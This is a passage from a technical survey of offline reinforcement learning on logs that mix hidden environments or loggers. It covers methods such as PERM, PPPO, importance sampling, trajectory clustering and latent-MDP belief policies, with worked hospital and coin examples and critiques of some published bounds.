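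M^π(s, a, X) = Σ_t γ^t P(s_{t+1} ∈ X | s, a, π).

The value of an action for any task is the sum of M over future states, weighted by that task's rewards. An error in M at some state therefore affects every task that rewards that state.

The counterexample to Lemma 1, in which the average MDP leads from s0 to the goal but no real episode does, shows how this could happen. If both environments supply equal numbers of records from each state and γ = 0.9, the pooled data imply a successor measure of 0.9 × ¼ = 0.225 for reaching the goal from s0, but the true value is 0. In any task that rewards reaching the goal, s0 will therefore look more promising than it is.

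Two other studies show offline methods beating imitation when the learner has access to the history:

- Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Imagined Autocurricula*, trained a world model, a network that predicts the next image, on logs from seven Procgen games. The model uses the last four images and actions, and the agent, which also has a memory, learns entirely inside its predictions, with more practice on the starting points where it still has most to learn. It scored significantly higher on unseen levels than earlier offline methods. The method changes the model, the memory and the training schedule together, so this result doesn't show that inferring the level was what helped.
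- *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL* (2025) used more than 150 datasets from gridworlds and simulated robots to train transformers that adapt to a task from their history. Training them to maximize reward worked better on average than training them to predict the next logged action. Conservative versions were generally more robust when coverage or data quality was poor, with some exceptions.

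### Conflicting loggers in one environment

A log can also pool data from several loggers who worked in the same environment. All the transitions then come from one MDP, so the average MDP is the real one. But a learner that stays close to the loggers' actions can still fail if the loggers disagree.

Suppose half the drivers in a log avoid an obstacle by steering to −1 and the other half by steering to +1. A policy trained to minimize its squared distance from the logged actions steers to 0 and hits the obstacle. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Constraint Conflict in Offline RL*, address this problem in methods that combine a value estimate with a penalty for straying from the log. Their method weights each logged action a by its closeness to the current policy's action π(s),

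w(s, a) = 1 / (‖π(s) − a‖² + ε_w),

where ε_w is a small constant that prevents division by zero. It discards actions with a low relative weight and penalizes the policy's distance from the weighted geometric median of the rest, the point with the smallest weighted sum of distances to them. If the policy currently steers to 0.4, the two logged actions have relative weights of about 0.16 and 0.84. A weighted mean would pull the policy toward 0.69, between the two, but the weighted median is exactly +1.

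This method had the best average score on five of nine simulated locomotion tasks, and on all nine it scored higher than TD3+BC, a common method with a simple imitation penalty. The nearest logged action may not be the better one, so the method still depends on the value estimate to choose well.

The two kinds of pooling call for different information. Labels for the drivers would separate the conflicting actions, but environment labels would not help because there is only one environment. The conflict is milder in the Procgen mixed log, because an imitation network with discrete actions can give both players' moves some probability instead of choosing a move in between. A log from several hospitals is likely to combine both problems, since patients and treatment habits differ between sites. The treatment a patient received is then evidence of which site they were at, so the loggers are context-aware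 as a group even if every doctor follows a fixed protocol.

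## Evaluating each environment separately, with recorded or inferred labels

If the hospital log does record which site each trajectory came from, a learner can estimate a policy's value at each site from that site's records and then average the estimates, following the definition of the averaged value J. Each Bellman backup uses data from only one environment, so no estimate joins steps from different sites. Splitting the log also removes the confounding that comes from the environment. In the Simpson example, averaging b's success rates in the two environments gives its true value of 0.6. Loggers who act on some other unrecorded factor within a site would still distort the estimates there.

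Wang and colleagues build two algorithms on this idea, pessimistic empirical risk minimisation (PERM) and pessimistic proximal policy optimisation (PPPO). Both use the same routine to evaluate one policy in one environment.

### Pessimistic policy evaluation

The routine takes a policy π and the records of environment i. It sets the value after the last step to zero and works backward. At each step h it does three things:

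1. For every state and action, it estimates the expected reward plus the value of the next state, using only environment i's records of step h. It also computes an uncertainty Γ_{i,h}(s, a), large enough that all the estimates are within Γ of the truth with high probability.
2. It subtracts Γ from the estimate and clips the result to lie between 0 and H − h + 1, the most that the remaining steps can pay. This gives Q̂_{i,h}(s, a).
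3. It averages over the policy's own choices: V̂_{i,h}(s) = Σ_a π_h(a | s) Q̂_{i,h}(s, a).

Ordinary pessimistic value iteration would take the best action in the last line instead of averaging over the policy's own action probabilities. If the uncertainty bounds hold, the final estimate never exceeds the true value of π in environment i, and it falls short by at most twice the sum of the uncertainties along the path that π takes there. When every state-action pair has its own feature, the uncertainty Γ is proportional to 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of records of that pair.

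### PERM

PERM has two lines. It sorts each environment's trajectories into transitions by step, and then returns

π_PERM = the policy in Π that maximises (1/n) Σ_i V̂_{i,1}^π(s_1),

where n is the number of environments in the log and Π is the set of policies the learner may choose from.

With labels, the log of 2,400 safe, go and detour episodes gives each environment 400 records of each starting action. Under the same penalty of 2/√N, safe scores 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 in both environments, and go and the detour score 0 in both after clipping. PERM therefore chooses safe, whereas the pessimistic method on the pooled log chose go. The penalty on safe is 0.1 instead of the pooled log's 0.07 because each environment has only half the records.

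The maximisation is the hard part, because even with unlimited data, when the penalties vanish, finding the best single Markov policy for known environments is NP-hard. Wang and colleagues assume that this problem can be solved. Running coordinate ascent (CADP) on the estimated models could approximate the solution.

Theorem 5.5 limits the averaged gap of PERM's policy. With K trajectories from each environment and probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most

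7 √( 2 log(6𝒩/δ) / n ) + (2/n) Σ_i Σ_h E_{i,π*}[ Γ_{i,h}(s_h, a_h) ].

Here π* is the best single Markov policy, and 𝒩 is the number of policies needed to approximate every policy in Π to within 1/(Hn). The left part, which Wang and colleagues call the supervised learning error, arises because the learner sees n environments drawn from a larger population. The right part, the reinforcement learning error, adds up the uncertainties that π* would meet in each environment, so the log needs to cover the actions of π* but not those of every policy.

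The sampling term is too small as stated. The proof uses a concentration bound for values of order 1, but an episode with per-step rewards between 0 and 1 can return up to H. Consider 100-step episodes with one state and two actions, where action 1 gives a reward of 1 per step in 55% of environments and action 2 does in the rest. Suppose PERM chooses between always taking action 1 and always taking action 2, with unlimited data from 100 sampled environments. In about 13% of such draws, action 1 is the rewarded action in fewer than 50 environments, so PERM picks action 2 and gets an average return 10 lower than action 1 would give. With δ = 0.1, the theorem would limit this loss to 2.2 in at least 90% of draws. Multiplying the sampling term by H fixes the bound.

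### Why more trajectories can't replace more environments

If a logging policy explores every environment well, the coverage term shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. The sampling term doesn't contain K at all. The same split appears in the variance of the simplest estimate of J(π), an average of returns:

variance = (variance of V_c(π) between environments) / n + (variance of returns within an environment) / (nK).

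Raising K to infinity removes only the part on the right.

For example, suppose every hospital ward treats only one of the two ARDS types, 27% of wards treat the highly inflamed type, and a learner has perfect data from ten wards. At the fluid trial's death rates, if five or more of the ten wards treat inflamed patients, the learner will recommend the uniform fluid rule that is worse for the whole population. This happens about 10% of the time, and more patients from the same wards would not change the recommendation. With 100 wards, the chance of this mistake is about one in ten thousand.

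Mediratta and colleagues' video game experiments fit this pattern, since training on more levels improved performance on unseen levels far more than adding data from the same levels.

Most multi-site logs have few sites. With five hospitals, only two candidate policies and δ = 0.1, the sampling term is 9.7 even without the missing factor of H, so the theorem's bound is almost uninformative for ten-step episodes. If the policy will run only in the same five hospitals, the learner doesn't need to generalise to others, so the sampling term disappears and essentially only the coverage term remains.

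Spreading a fixed number of trajectories over as many environments as possible minimises the variance above. But the evaluation routine needs enough records in each environment to estimate that environment's transitions, which limits how thinly the trajectories can be spread. Corollary 6.4 requires K to be at least about 40d/c_min, up to a logarithmic factor, where d is the number of features and c_min measures how well the worst-explored environment is covered.

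### PPPO

PERM has to keep n models and evaluate every candidate policy in all of them. PPPO visits the environments one after another instead, in this order:

1. It divides each environment's trajectories among the H steps, so that each trajectory supplies only one transition. This keeps the estimates at different steps independent.
2. It starts with a policy π_0 that chooses uniformly at random, and with all action values at zero.
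3. For i = 1 to n, it makes actions with a high estimated value in the previous environment more likely: π_{i,h}(a | s) ∝ π_{i−1,h}(a | s) · exp(α Q̂_{i−1,h}(s, a)).
4. Before moving on, it evaluates the new policy π_i in environment i with the pessimistic routine, which gives Q̂_i.
5. At the end it returns one of π_1, …, π_n at random.

The step size α is 1/(H√n). Theorem 5.10 states that with probability at least 2/3 the averaged gap is at most

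10 [ √( H² log|A| / n ) + (1/n) Σ_i Σ_h E_{i,π*}[ Γ_{i,h}(s_h, a_h) ] ],

where |A| is the number of actions. The size of the policy class no longer appears, which would be a real advantage over PERM.

But the theorem is false when the environments' transitions differ. Repeating the update in line 3 gives every action a weight of exp(α Σ_j Q̂_j(s, a)), so PPPO adds up the action values of all environments, even those that rarely reach the state. The WSU planning method has the same flaw. In the variant of the three-action example where the agent can collect or leave at X, PPPO settles on collecting as the number of environments grows, because collecting is worth 0.5 on average and leaving 0.45. But go leads to X only in environment 1, where collecting earns nothing. PPPO therefore chooses safe and earns 0.2, while going and then leaving earns 0.225. Adding 1 to all the starting rewards and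 rescaling puts every reward between 0 and 1 without changing the comparison. The theorem's bound falls to zero as n and K grow, but the loss doesn't. If safe earned 0.05 instead of 0.2, the loss would be 0.175.

The mistake is in a sum that is supposed to telescope. The proof measures how far each policy is from π* in the states that π* visits, and cancels the distance after one environment against the distance before the next. This works only if π* visits each state with the same frequency in every environment, which is true when the environments differ only in their rewards or when there is a single decision. Even then, the proof supports a sampling term about H times larger than claimed. PERM doesn't have this problem, because it compares the values of whole policies.

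### Merging environments into groups

A log may cover thousands of environments with few trajectories in each. Wang and colleagues therefore also analyse a version of PERM that pools the n environments into m groups of equal size and treats each group's average MDP as one environment. Theorem C.1 bounds its averaged gap by

2 √( 2 log(6𝒩/δ) / n ) + (2/m) Σ_j Σ_h E_j[ Γ′_{j,h} ] + 5/m + 2 max_π | (1/n) Σ_i V_i(π) − (1/m) Σ_j V̄_j(π) |,

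where V̄_j(π) is the value of π in the average MDP of group j, Γ′ is the uncertainty of the merged estimates, and 𝒩 now uses a precision of 1/(Hm). The sampling term still depends on n, since merging doesn't discard any environments, and it again lacks a factor of H. Each model now has n/m times as many trajectories, so its uncertainty falls by a factor of about √(n/m). The term 5/m comes from how coarsely the proof approximates the policy class, and a finer approximation would make it 5/n.

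The final term is the error from merging environments, which is the mismatch from Theorem A.1 applied within each group. It is zero when every environment has its own group and equals the full error of the pooled log when there is only one group.

When there are several groups but fewer than one per environment, the added loss depends on which environments share a group. For example, if two of four hospitals behave like environment 1 in the three-action example and the other two like environment 2, grouping the matching hospitals together adds no error. If each group instead contains one hospital of each kind, the action "go" has a value of 0.25 in both average MDPs, and the learner loses 0.2 in every environment, as it would without labels. For milder differences, the second-order limit gives a rough guide. With ten-step episodes and equal data weights, groups whose members are within 0.1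 of their average in L1 distance add at most 1.2 to the loss, and groups within 0.02 add at most 0.05.

Theorem C.1 takes the grouping as given and gives no method for finding a good one. The corresponding theorem for PPPO is much weaker because its bound includes the average distance between each environment's values and the population's, which stays large even with perfect groups and unlimited data.

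### Reweighting whole trajectories

Without labels, a learner can still estimate J correctly if the loggers were context-blind and it knows how they chose. The method is importance sampling, which reweights logged trajectories to resemble those of another policy. Under a policy π, a trajectory τ has probability

P_π(τ) = Σ_c p(c) Π_h π_h(a_h | s_h) P_{c,h}(r_h, s_{h+1} | s_h, a_h)

= [ Π_h π_h(a_h | s_h) ] × Σ_c p(c) Π_h P_{c,h}(r_h, s_{h+1} | s_h, a_h).

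The policy's probabilities move out of the sum because π doesn't depend on c. Everything about the environments is in the sum on the right, which is the same for every context-blind policy. Dividing by the probability under the logging policy therefore cancels it:

w(τ) = P_π(τ) / P_log(τ) = Π_h π_h(a_h | s_h) / π_log,h(a_h | s_h),

J(π) = E_log[ w(τ) (r_1 + … + r_H) ].

In the hospital log, the doctors gave treatment X with probability 3/4, so each patient who received it has a weight of 4/3 under the policy "always X". Of those patients, 1,365 recovered, which gives a recovery rate of 1,365 × (4/3) / 2,000 = 91%. For Y the weight is 4, and the 395 recoveries give 395 × 4 / 2,000 = 79%. Both figures are exactly right, whereas the average MDP gives 88% for both treatments.

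The same calculation works however many environments there are and however they differ, as long as the loggers sometimes took each action that π takes. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes under Sequential Ignorability* (Hu and Wager, 2021) gives a setting where the calculation's conditions hold. In some trials of health apps, the app randomly decides whether to send a prompt, with known probabilities that depend only on what it has recorded. Users' fixed traits can then be part of the hidden state without biasing the estimate.

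The method needs many trajectories because of its weights. If the loggers choose between two actions at random and π always takes the same one, a matching trajectory has a weight of 2^H and all others have a weight of zero. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) analyses such a case and gives the chance that N trajectories include a match as 1 − (1 − 1/2^H)^N. With 20 steps and a million trajectories, that is 61%, so often only one or two trajectories, or none, contribute to the estimate.

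*Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) cites a proof that, under some additional assumptions, the variance grows at least exponentially with H. A common refinement weights each reward only by the choices made up to that step, which helps for early rewards. *Future-Dependent Value-Based Off-Policy Evaluation in POMDPs* (2022) tested this refinement and still found large errors caused by the variance.

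The loss of effective sample size is modest when π is close to the loggers' policies. If π takes the first of the two actions 60% of the time instead of 50%, each step multiplies the average squared weight by 1.04. After 20 steps, the effective sample size is still about 46% of the log's actual size. Importance sampling is thus better suited to checking small changes in a treatment policy than to finding a very different one.

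Hu and Wager reduce the error on long trajectories by weighting only the most recent choices. If the effect of old actions on a user's state fades, those actions no longer need correcting, and the data still reflect each user's fixed traits because the records come from that user. The error then shrinks polynomially with the total number of observations, more slowly than in a fully observed MDP, and they prove that no method can do better under the same assumptions. The average over a population also carries an error of about 1/√n for n users, however long their trajectories. The method would fail on an episode that gets stuck in X until the end, because the effect of its early actions doesn't fade.

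### What this means for the impossibility claim

Without labels, a learner could use importance sampling to estimate J for each Markov policy and return the policy with the highest estimate. This is a counterexample to Wang and colleagues' conclusion that, without labels, every offline method that outputs a Markov policy converges to the optimum of the average MDP. Kausik and colleagues show in a general lemma that if every estimate is within some error of the true value, the chosen policy's J is at most twice that error below that of the best Markov policy. With enough trajectories from context-blind loggers, the learner finds the best single Markov policy.

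The claim is correct for methods that learn only from separate transitions, because they discard the link between steps. It is also nearly correct in practice for long episodes, which would require too many trajectories to collect.

When loggers are context-aware, the logging probability π_log(a | s, c) depends on the environment, so it stays inside the sum and doesn't cancel. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments* (2019) points out that these probabilities can't be estimated from the data, because nobody recorded the hidden variable. Replacing them with the overall action frequencies brings back the earlier error. In the Simpson log, each action has an overall frequency of one half, so the weights are 2 and the estimates are again 0.74 for a and 0.36 for b. In the setting of Wang and colleagues, where loggers can differ between environments, no method can solve every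 problem without labels or other outside information.

### Sorting trajectories by their dynamics

A learner can also try to recover the missing labels. If trajectories are long enough, each one contains its own evidence of which environment produced it. Kausik, Tan and Tewari (2022), in *Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains and MDPs*, developed a method that sorts trajectories into U groups, where U is the number of environments, which the analyst has to supply. It works in four stages:

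1. **Find the directions that matter.** The method cuts every trajectory into four equal segments and uses the second and the fourth, which are far enough apart to be nearly independent. In each segment it estimates how often each next state followed a given state and action. It multiplies the estimates from the two segments and averages the products over trajectories. The result approximates Σ_c p(c) P_c P_cᵀ, where P_c is the list of next-state probabilities in environment c, and its U leading eigenvectors span all these lists.
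2. **Measure distances.** For every pair of trajectories, the method subtracts one's next-state frequencies from the other's and projects the difference onto those directions, which removes most of the noise. Multiplying the differences from the two segments gives a squared distance that is close to zero on average for trajectories from the same environment. The method takes the largest value over all frequently visited state-action pairs.
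3. **Form clusters.** It links trajectories whose distance is below a threshold, which the analyst reads off a histogram, and applies a standard clustering algorithm to the resulting graph. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between estimating the models and reassigning the trajectories, can then refine the clusters.
4. **Estimate the models.** Counting transitions within each cluster gives one MDP per environment, and the method can assign further trajectories to whichever cluster they resemble.

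The guarantee needs two conditions. Under the loggers' policies, visits in each environment must settle into a steady pattern within a mixing time t_mix. Every two environments must also share at least one state-action pair that is visited with frequency at least α in both and whose next-state probabilities differ by at least Δ between them. About U²S trajectories of length U^{3/2} t_mix are then enough to recover every label, where S is the number of states, ignoring logarithmic factors and constants that depend on α, Δ and the rarest environment. On a gridworld with two MDPs, the method sorted 96.6% of trajectories correctly, compared with 73.2% for EM from a random start.

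Assigning trajectories to their environments is harder than detecting that there is more than one environment. With coins that land heads 55% and 45% of the time, about 210 trajectories of 20 flips are enough to show that the flips within a trajectory are correlated. But guessing a trajectory's coin from its 20 flips is right only 67% of the time, and it takes about 900 flips to be right with a margin of three standard errors. If a third of the trajectories are put in the wrong cluster, each cluster is still a pooled log, with weights of two thirds and one third, and its transitions are those of an average MDP.

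### From clusters to policy values

Kausik and colleagues use this method to evaluate policies when the hidden variable is fixed throughout each trajectory. They cluster the trajectories, evaluate the policy separately in each cluster, and average the values weighted by each cluster's share of the trajectories, which estimates the probability of that environment. The method allows the logging policies to depend on the hidden variable, because that variable is constant within a correct cluster.

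Theorem 7 gives the number of trajectories, N, needed for an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. N must exceed a constant times the largest of four quantities, and each trajectory must be longer than a multiple of t_mix · log N.

| What it pays for | Trajectories needed |
|---|---|
| Recovering the clusters exactly | U² S N₀ log(1/δ) |
| Estimating how common each environment is | log(U/δ) / min(ε²/H², p_min²) |
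| Evaluating the policy within clusters | H² τ_a τ_s S A log(U/δ) / ε² |
| Covering the rarest relevant state | τ_a H / d_min |

Here A is the number of actions, τ_a is the largest ratio of how often the evaluated policy takes an action to how often the loggers do, and τ_s is the same ratio for visits to a state. The term p_min is the probability of the rarest environment, and d_min is the loggers' lowest visit frequency among the states that the policy needs. N₀ is a constant that grows as the environments become harder to tell apart.

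None of these quantities is exponential in H. With 20 steps, 10 states, 4 actions that the loggers choose at random, τ_s = 2 and an error of 1 out of a possible return of 20, the evaluation row gives about 128,000 trajectories, ignoring constants and logarithms. Importance sampling would need about a trillion to evaluate a policy that always takes the same action. The advantage depends on N₀, which grows without bound as the environments become more alike.

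Very similar environments matter less, though, because averaging them does little harm. Environments that differ greatly in places the trajectories rarely reach are a bigger problem. In Theorem 12's example, a state is a string of bits, each step changes at most one bit, and the environments differ only near the string of all ones. Logged episodes start from all zeros and are too short to get there, so the logs are identical, yet a policy started from all ones has very different values in the different environments. The theorem shows that every clustering method needs long trajectories. It doesn't show a loss for the logged starting state, since a policy that starts from all zeros can't reach the states near all ones in time either.

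Kausik and colleagues tested their approach on the sepsis simulator from the work on delphic uncertainty. They hid the patients' diabetes status, which the simulated doctors knew. The policy under evaluation averaged the doctors' choices for diabetic and non-diabetic patients. The researchers made clustering harder by removing glucose readings, which would have revealed diabetes. Over 30 trials with 60-step episodes, the spectral method sorted patients more accurately than EM from a random start, and its value estimates were generally closer to the truth. The cluster-based methods clearly outperformed ordinary fitted Q-evaluation and policy gradients that ignored diabetes.

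They also improved a policy by estimating the gradient of its value in each cluster and averaging the gradients. Because finding the best policy is NP-hard, their Theorem 8 guarantees only that this method converges to a point where the gradient is near zero. The test conditions favoured clustering because there were only two types of patient and episodes were long. Real intensive-care records are often much shorter.

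Clustering by dynamics can't help with single decisions, such as those in the Simpson log, where every trajectory ends after one action and one reward and so has no dynamics to cluster by. Correcting for the hidden context then requires outside information, such as the proxy variables that Venkatesh and Malikopoulos use, which must vary enough with that context for the correction to be computable.

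### When clusters follow the loggers

Trajectories also differ because different people made the decisions. Suppose two doctors with different habits each treat both types of patient, and an analyst asks for two clusters. If the algorithm separates the doctors, each cluster contains both types of patient, and evaluating a policy per cluster makes the averaging error in both. Kausik, Tan and Tewari's algorithm is partly exposed to this problem because its full distance can compare how often two trajectories visit each state-action pair, in addition to comparing next-state frequencies. How often a trajectory visits each pair depends on who made the decisions as well as on the environment.

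In *Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Wang and Du (2025) aim to group trajectories by the policy that logged them. Their algorithm, PG-Kmeans, trains an imitation policy on each cluster, moves every trajectory to the cluster whose policy is most likely to have chosen its actions, and repeats. Its objective doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so it can detect differences between environments only through the actions.

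On four simulated robots, each with data from a mediocre and an expert policy, the clusters matched the true policies with an agreement of 0.92 to 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each of those datasets comes from one environment, so clean clusters are not evidence of hidden environments. Agreement was only 0.02 and 0.12 in two other tasks, where the loggers' choices rarely conflicted. Hu and colleagues also prove that dividing trajectories into a given number of groups without conflicting actions is NP-complete, and that several groupings can be equally valid.

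An analyst can check whether clusters reflect different environments or only different loggers by comparing the next states and rewards that followed the same state and action at the same step in each cluster. If these agree, the clusters differ only in their loggers and can be merged without loss. If they disagree, the clusters differ at least partly in their environments. Actions are useful evidence when the loggers are context-aware. For example, if loggers choose action a in 90% of easy decisions and 10% of hard ones, about ten decisions would be enough to identify the environment.

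### A latent variable for each patient

Clustering makes hard assignments and learns from each group separately, which leaves little data for small groups. Miao, Shahbaba and Qu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Individual Optimal Policy from Heterogeneous Data*, instead give each individual i a latent vector u_i. All individuals share one value function Q(s, a; u) and one policy π(a | s; u), and only u_i differs. Their method, P4L, requires records to be linked by person but doesn't require labels for each person's type. It is designed to find the best policy for each individual, and so to reduce the component gap as well as the averaged gap.

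P4L tests a candidate value function Q by its Bellman errors, the differences between r + γQ(s′, π(s′; u_i); u_i) and Q(s, a; u_i) in the records. It searches for the weighting of the records that makes the average error largest, and keeps Q if that error is below a tolerance α. It scores each policy by the lowest value that any remaining Q gives it, then chooses the policy and latent variables u_i with the highest score. A penalty pulls each u_i toward the nearest of several centres, so that similar people get similar policies.

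The coverage condition is weaker than for separate learning. Each state-action pair that a patient's best policy needs must appear in someone's records, but not necessarily that patient's. Other people's records are informative about this patient only through the shared functions. If a patient never received a drug, P4L predicts the response from u_i, which it has estimated from that patient's other responses. The condition therefore relies on the shared model being correct.

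With N people, T steps each and known groups, the average loss shrinks at a rate near 1/√(NT). By Theorem 3, the same rate holds without known groups if the groups' latent variables are far enough apart, T grows at least as fast as N, and the algorithm finds a particular local optimum. For a group that makes up a share p of the population, the bound on the loss is 1/p times as large, whereas separate learning with known labels would multiply it by only 1/√p. For a group that makes up 10% of the population, the bound is therefore about three times as large as with separate learning. Miao and colleagues explain that larger groups can overwhelm smaller ones because the method minimises the average loss.

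The P4L experiment used CartPole, a simulated cart that has to keep a pole upright for up to 300 steps. The log mixed 100 trajectories from each of three carts that differ in one physical property. Fitted Q-iteration and V-learning treat the log as data from one environment, and auto-clustered policy iteration (ACPI) learns a separate policy for each cluster. The table shows the average number of steps before the pole fell.

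| Method | Cart 1 | Cart 2 | Cart 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P4L, three groups (the true number) | 92 | 183 | 226 |
| P4L, number of groups chosen from the data | 98 | 174 | 213 |
| P4L, two groups | 58 | 73 | 121 |
| ACPI | 89 | 168 | 200 |
| Fitted Q-iteration | 63 | 66 | 100 |
| V-learning | 33 | 72 | 95 |

Most of the gain disappears with too few groups. The results don't show how much of the gap to fitted Q-iteration comes from averaging the dynamics, because P4L also has a separate policy for each cart, and even the best single policy might score well below P4L. Importance sampling couldn't have helped here, since the logging policy always pushed toward the side the pole was leaning.

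Miao and colleagues also applied P4L to the records of 16,356 sepsis patients in intensive care, using the negative of an organ-failure score as the reward. The estimated value was −5.40 for P4L, −6.13 for the clinicians' decisions, −6.54 for ACPI and −7.09 for fitted Q-iteration, where higher is better. The standard errors, between 1.8 and 2.7, are larger than any of these differences. The values also come from a personalised simulator trained on the same records, so its errors may favour methods that assume a similar structure.

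P4L learns a latent variable only for people who are already in the log. A patient admitted later has no u_i, and the method can't choose a policy for that patient without first seeing some responses to treatment.

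## Policies that work out the environment while acting

A patient who arrives after training has no group label and no fitted latent variable, but their responses to the first treatments are evidence of which group they belong to. In the two-door example, the agent could tell after one failed try which door would open. A history-dependent policy can use such evidence to come close to the best policy for each environment without ever receiving a label.

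### Updating the belief

The belief b_h(c) is the probability of environment c given everything the agent has seen in the episode up to step h. It starts at p(c). After each step, Bayes' rule multiplies it by the probability that environment c would produce the observed reward and next state, then rescales:

b_{h+1}(c) = b_h(c) P_{c,h}(r_h, s_{h+1} | s_h, a_h) / Σ_k b_h(k) P_{k,h}(r_h, s_{h+1} | s_h, a_h).

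The probability of the agent's own action cancels because an agent that can't see c would choose a_h with the same probability in every environment.

With the 90% and 10% coins, each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 90% coin by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each tail divides them by 9. Three heads in a row give odds of 729 to 1, or a 99.9% probability that the coin is the 90% one. Two heads and a tail give odds of 9 to 1. If the coins instead land heads 55% and 45% of the time, three heads give odds of 1.8 to 1.

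To see how much the belief helps, suppose a flip costs 0.6 and pays 1 for heads, and the agent may decline to flip. Flipping the 90% coin then gains 0.3 on average, and flipping the 10% coin loses 0.5. In the average MDP the coin is fair and each flip loses 0.1 on average, so the optimal policy never flips. No Markov policy does better, because the state never changes. An agent that remembers the results can flip once and continue as long as it has seen at least as many heads as tails. The table gives the average gain in episodes of up to ten flips.

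| Policy | 90% coin | 10% coin | Averaged value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never flip | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always flip | 3.00 | −5.00 | −1.00 |
| Flip while heads are at least level with tails | 2.71 | −0.62 | 1.04 |
| Know the coin in advance | 3.00 | 0 | 1.50 |

The third policy has the highest value, averaged over the two coins, that is possible without knowing which coin is in play. It falls short of the optimal values for the individual coins by 0.29 and 0.62, whereas never flipping falls short by 3 with the good coin.

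### Making the belief part of the state

Formally, a hidden environment is a partially observable MDP whose full state is the pair (s, c). The agent sees s, and c never changes. The standard solution replaces c with the belief, because the pair (s, b) does evolve as an ordinary MDP. Its rewards and transitions are

r⁺(s, b, a) = Σ_c b(c) r_c(s, a) and P⁺(s′ | s, b, a) = Σ_c b(c) P_c(s′ | s, a).

These are also averages over environments. But the average MDP has a single set of weights for each state, action and step, while the belief depends on the route the episode took. In the safe, go and detour example, the belief identifies the environment by the time the agent reaches X, so X gets its true value after either route. Backward induction over pairs (s, b) therefore makes no averaging error.

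*Offline Meta Learning of Exploration* (Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar, 2020) proves that if one context-blind policy produced the complete trajectories in a log, the reward and next state that follow each history already have the probabilities in r⁺ and P⁺. A learner can therefore replace every logged state s with the pair (s, b) and run an ordinary off-policy method. The hard part is computing the correct belief b for every logged step, which requires a model of the environments.

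### How hard latent MDPs are

Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021), in *RL for Latent MDPs*, study a learner that plays many episodes, each in a hidden environment drawn from the same n possibilities. They call this setting a latent MDP. Even when every environment's parameters are known, computing the exact best history-dependent policy is PSPACE-hard, which is thought to be harder than NP-hard. Approximate planners that discretise the belief over environments take time exponential in n.

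If there are n equally likely environments and rewards are never negative, the best Markov policy earns at least 1/n of what the best history-dependent policy earns. This is because a Markov policy can always act optimally for the environment with the highest attainable return. It collects that return with probability 1/n, and no policy can average more than that return. The earlier one-state problem, where the Markov policy earned 50 and the history-dependent policy earned 99.5, comes close to this limit for n = 2.

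When the environments' parameters are unknown, the learner may need an enormous number of episodes. Theorem 3.1 of Kwon and colleagues constructs latent MDPs in which finding a policy within ε of the best takes on the order of

(SA/n)ⁿ / ε²

episodes. The construction resembles a combination lock. Only one sequence of n actions earns a reward, and only in one environment. Every wrong sequence earns nothing and reveals nothing. With 100 state-action pairs, ignoring constants and the factor 1/ε², the bound is 2,500 episodes for two environments, 3.2 million for five and 10 billion for ten. For a fixed number of environments, it does not grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

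Three years later, *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* (Kwon, Mannor and colleagues, 2024) gave an algorithm that needs no further assumptions and a number of episodes of the same general form, roughly (n⁴S⁶A⁴H⁷)^(2n−1) times smaller factors. For two environments with ten states, four actions and ten steps, that is about 7 × 10⁴⁹ episodes, so the result shows what is possible in principle, but the algorithm is impractical. Earlier work had avoided exponential growth in H only in special cases, such as the one in *Reward-Mixing MDPs with a Few Latent Contexts are Learnable* (2022), where the environments share their transitions.

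The 2024 paper proves that, with n hidden environments and suitable ways of collecting the data, an offline learner can predict any policy's trajectories if it knows the joint distribution of up to 2n − 1 of an episode's steps. For two environments that means three steps, the same length that separates mixtures of Markov chains. The data must therefore cover combinations of steps. Suppose every logged episode repeats its first action, left or right, at the second step. Both actions appear at both steps, which would be enough in a single MDP. But the log doesn't show how the outcome of going left predicts the reward of going right, so it can't be used to evaluate a policy that tries left and switches if that fails. The paper's coverage measure also depends on the hidden environment, so an analyst can't compute it from the log.

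### What labels and separation buy

Either of two conditions removes the need for exponentially many episodes. The first is that the learner is told, at the end of each training episode, which environment it was in. Kwon and colleagues prove that its total loss over K episodes is then at most about HS√(nAHK), however similar the environments are, so the bound on average loss per episode shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. This is a weaker requirement than having labels at deployment, because the policy still has to infer the environment as it acts. *Horizon-Free and Variance-Dependent Reinforcement Learning for Latent Markov Decision Processes* (2022) studies the same setting. A hospital network could meet this condition by recording the site or the later diagnosis in its training data.

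In simulations with seven environments, 15 states, three actions and 30 steps, the algorithm of Kwon and colleagues reached the optimal policy when it received these labels. When it had to infer them with expectation-maximisation from a random start, it could converge to a wrong model and a worse policy. With a good starting model, it reached the optimal policy without the labels.

The other condition is separation. A latent MDP is δ-separated if, for every state and action, any two environments differ by at least δ in total variation distance, which is half the L1 distance between their next-state distributions. Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs*, prove that guessing the likeliest environment after W transitions then fails with probability at most

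n · exp(−δ²W/2).

With five environments, the bound guarantees an error of at most 1% after about 50 steps if δ = 0.5, and after about 1,240 steps if δ = 0.1. The bound is cautious, because for the two coins, where δ = 0.8, it only limits the error after three flips to 77%, while guessing by majority is wrong 2.8% of the time.

The number of steps nevertheless has the right form. Chen and colleagues show that learning from a polynomial number of episodes is impossible in general unless episodes last on the order of log(n/ε)/δ² steps, and that slightly longer episodes are enough. They also construct separated environments that take on the order of A^(H−2) episodes to learn when episodes are much shorter. For problems with a single state, *Tractable Optimality in Episodic Latent MABs* (2022) cites a similar requirement for sorting episodes by environment, but the required length also grows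 with the number of actions.

Separation at every state and action is a demanding condition. For example, two wards that differ only in how patients respond to one drug don't meet it. Chen and colleagues require separation only under the best policy, but their learner must be given in advance a policy that tells the environments apart.

Even with long episodes, computing the best value in a known δ-separated latent MDP is NP-hard. Chen and colleagues' planner takes about (SA)^(2 log(n/ε)/δ²) time.

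### Adapting to what the log leaves open

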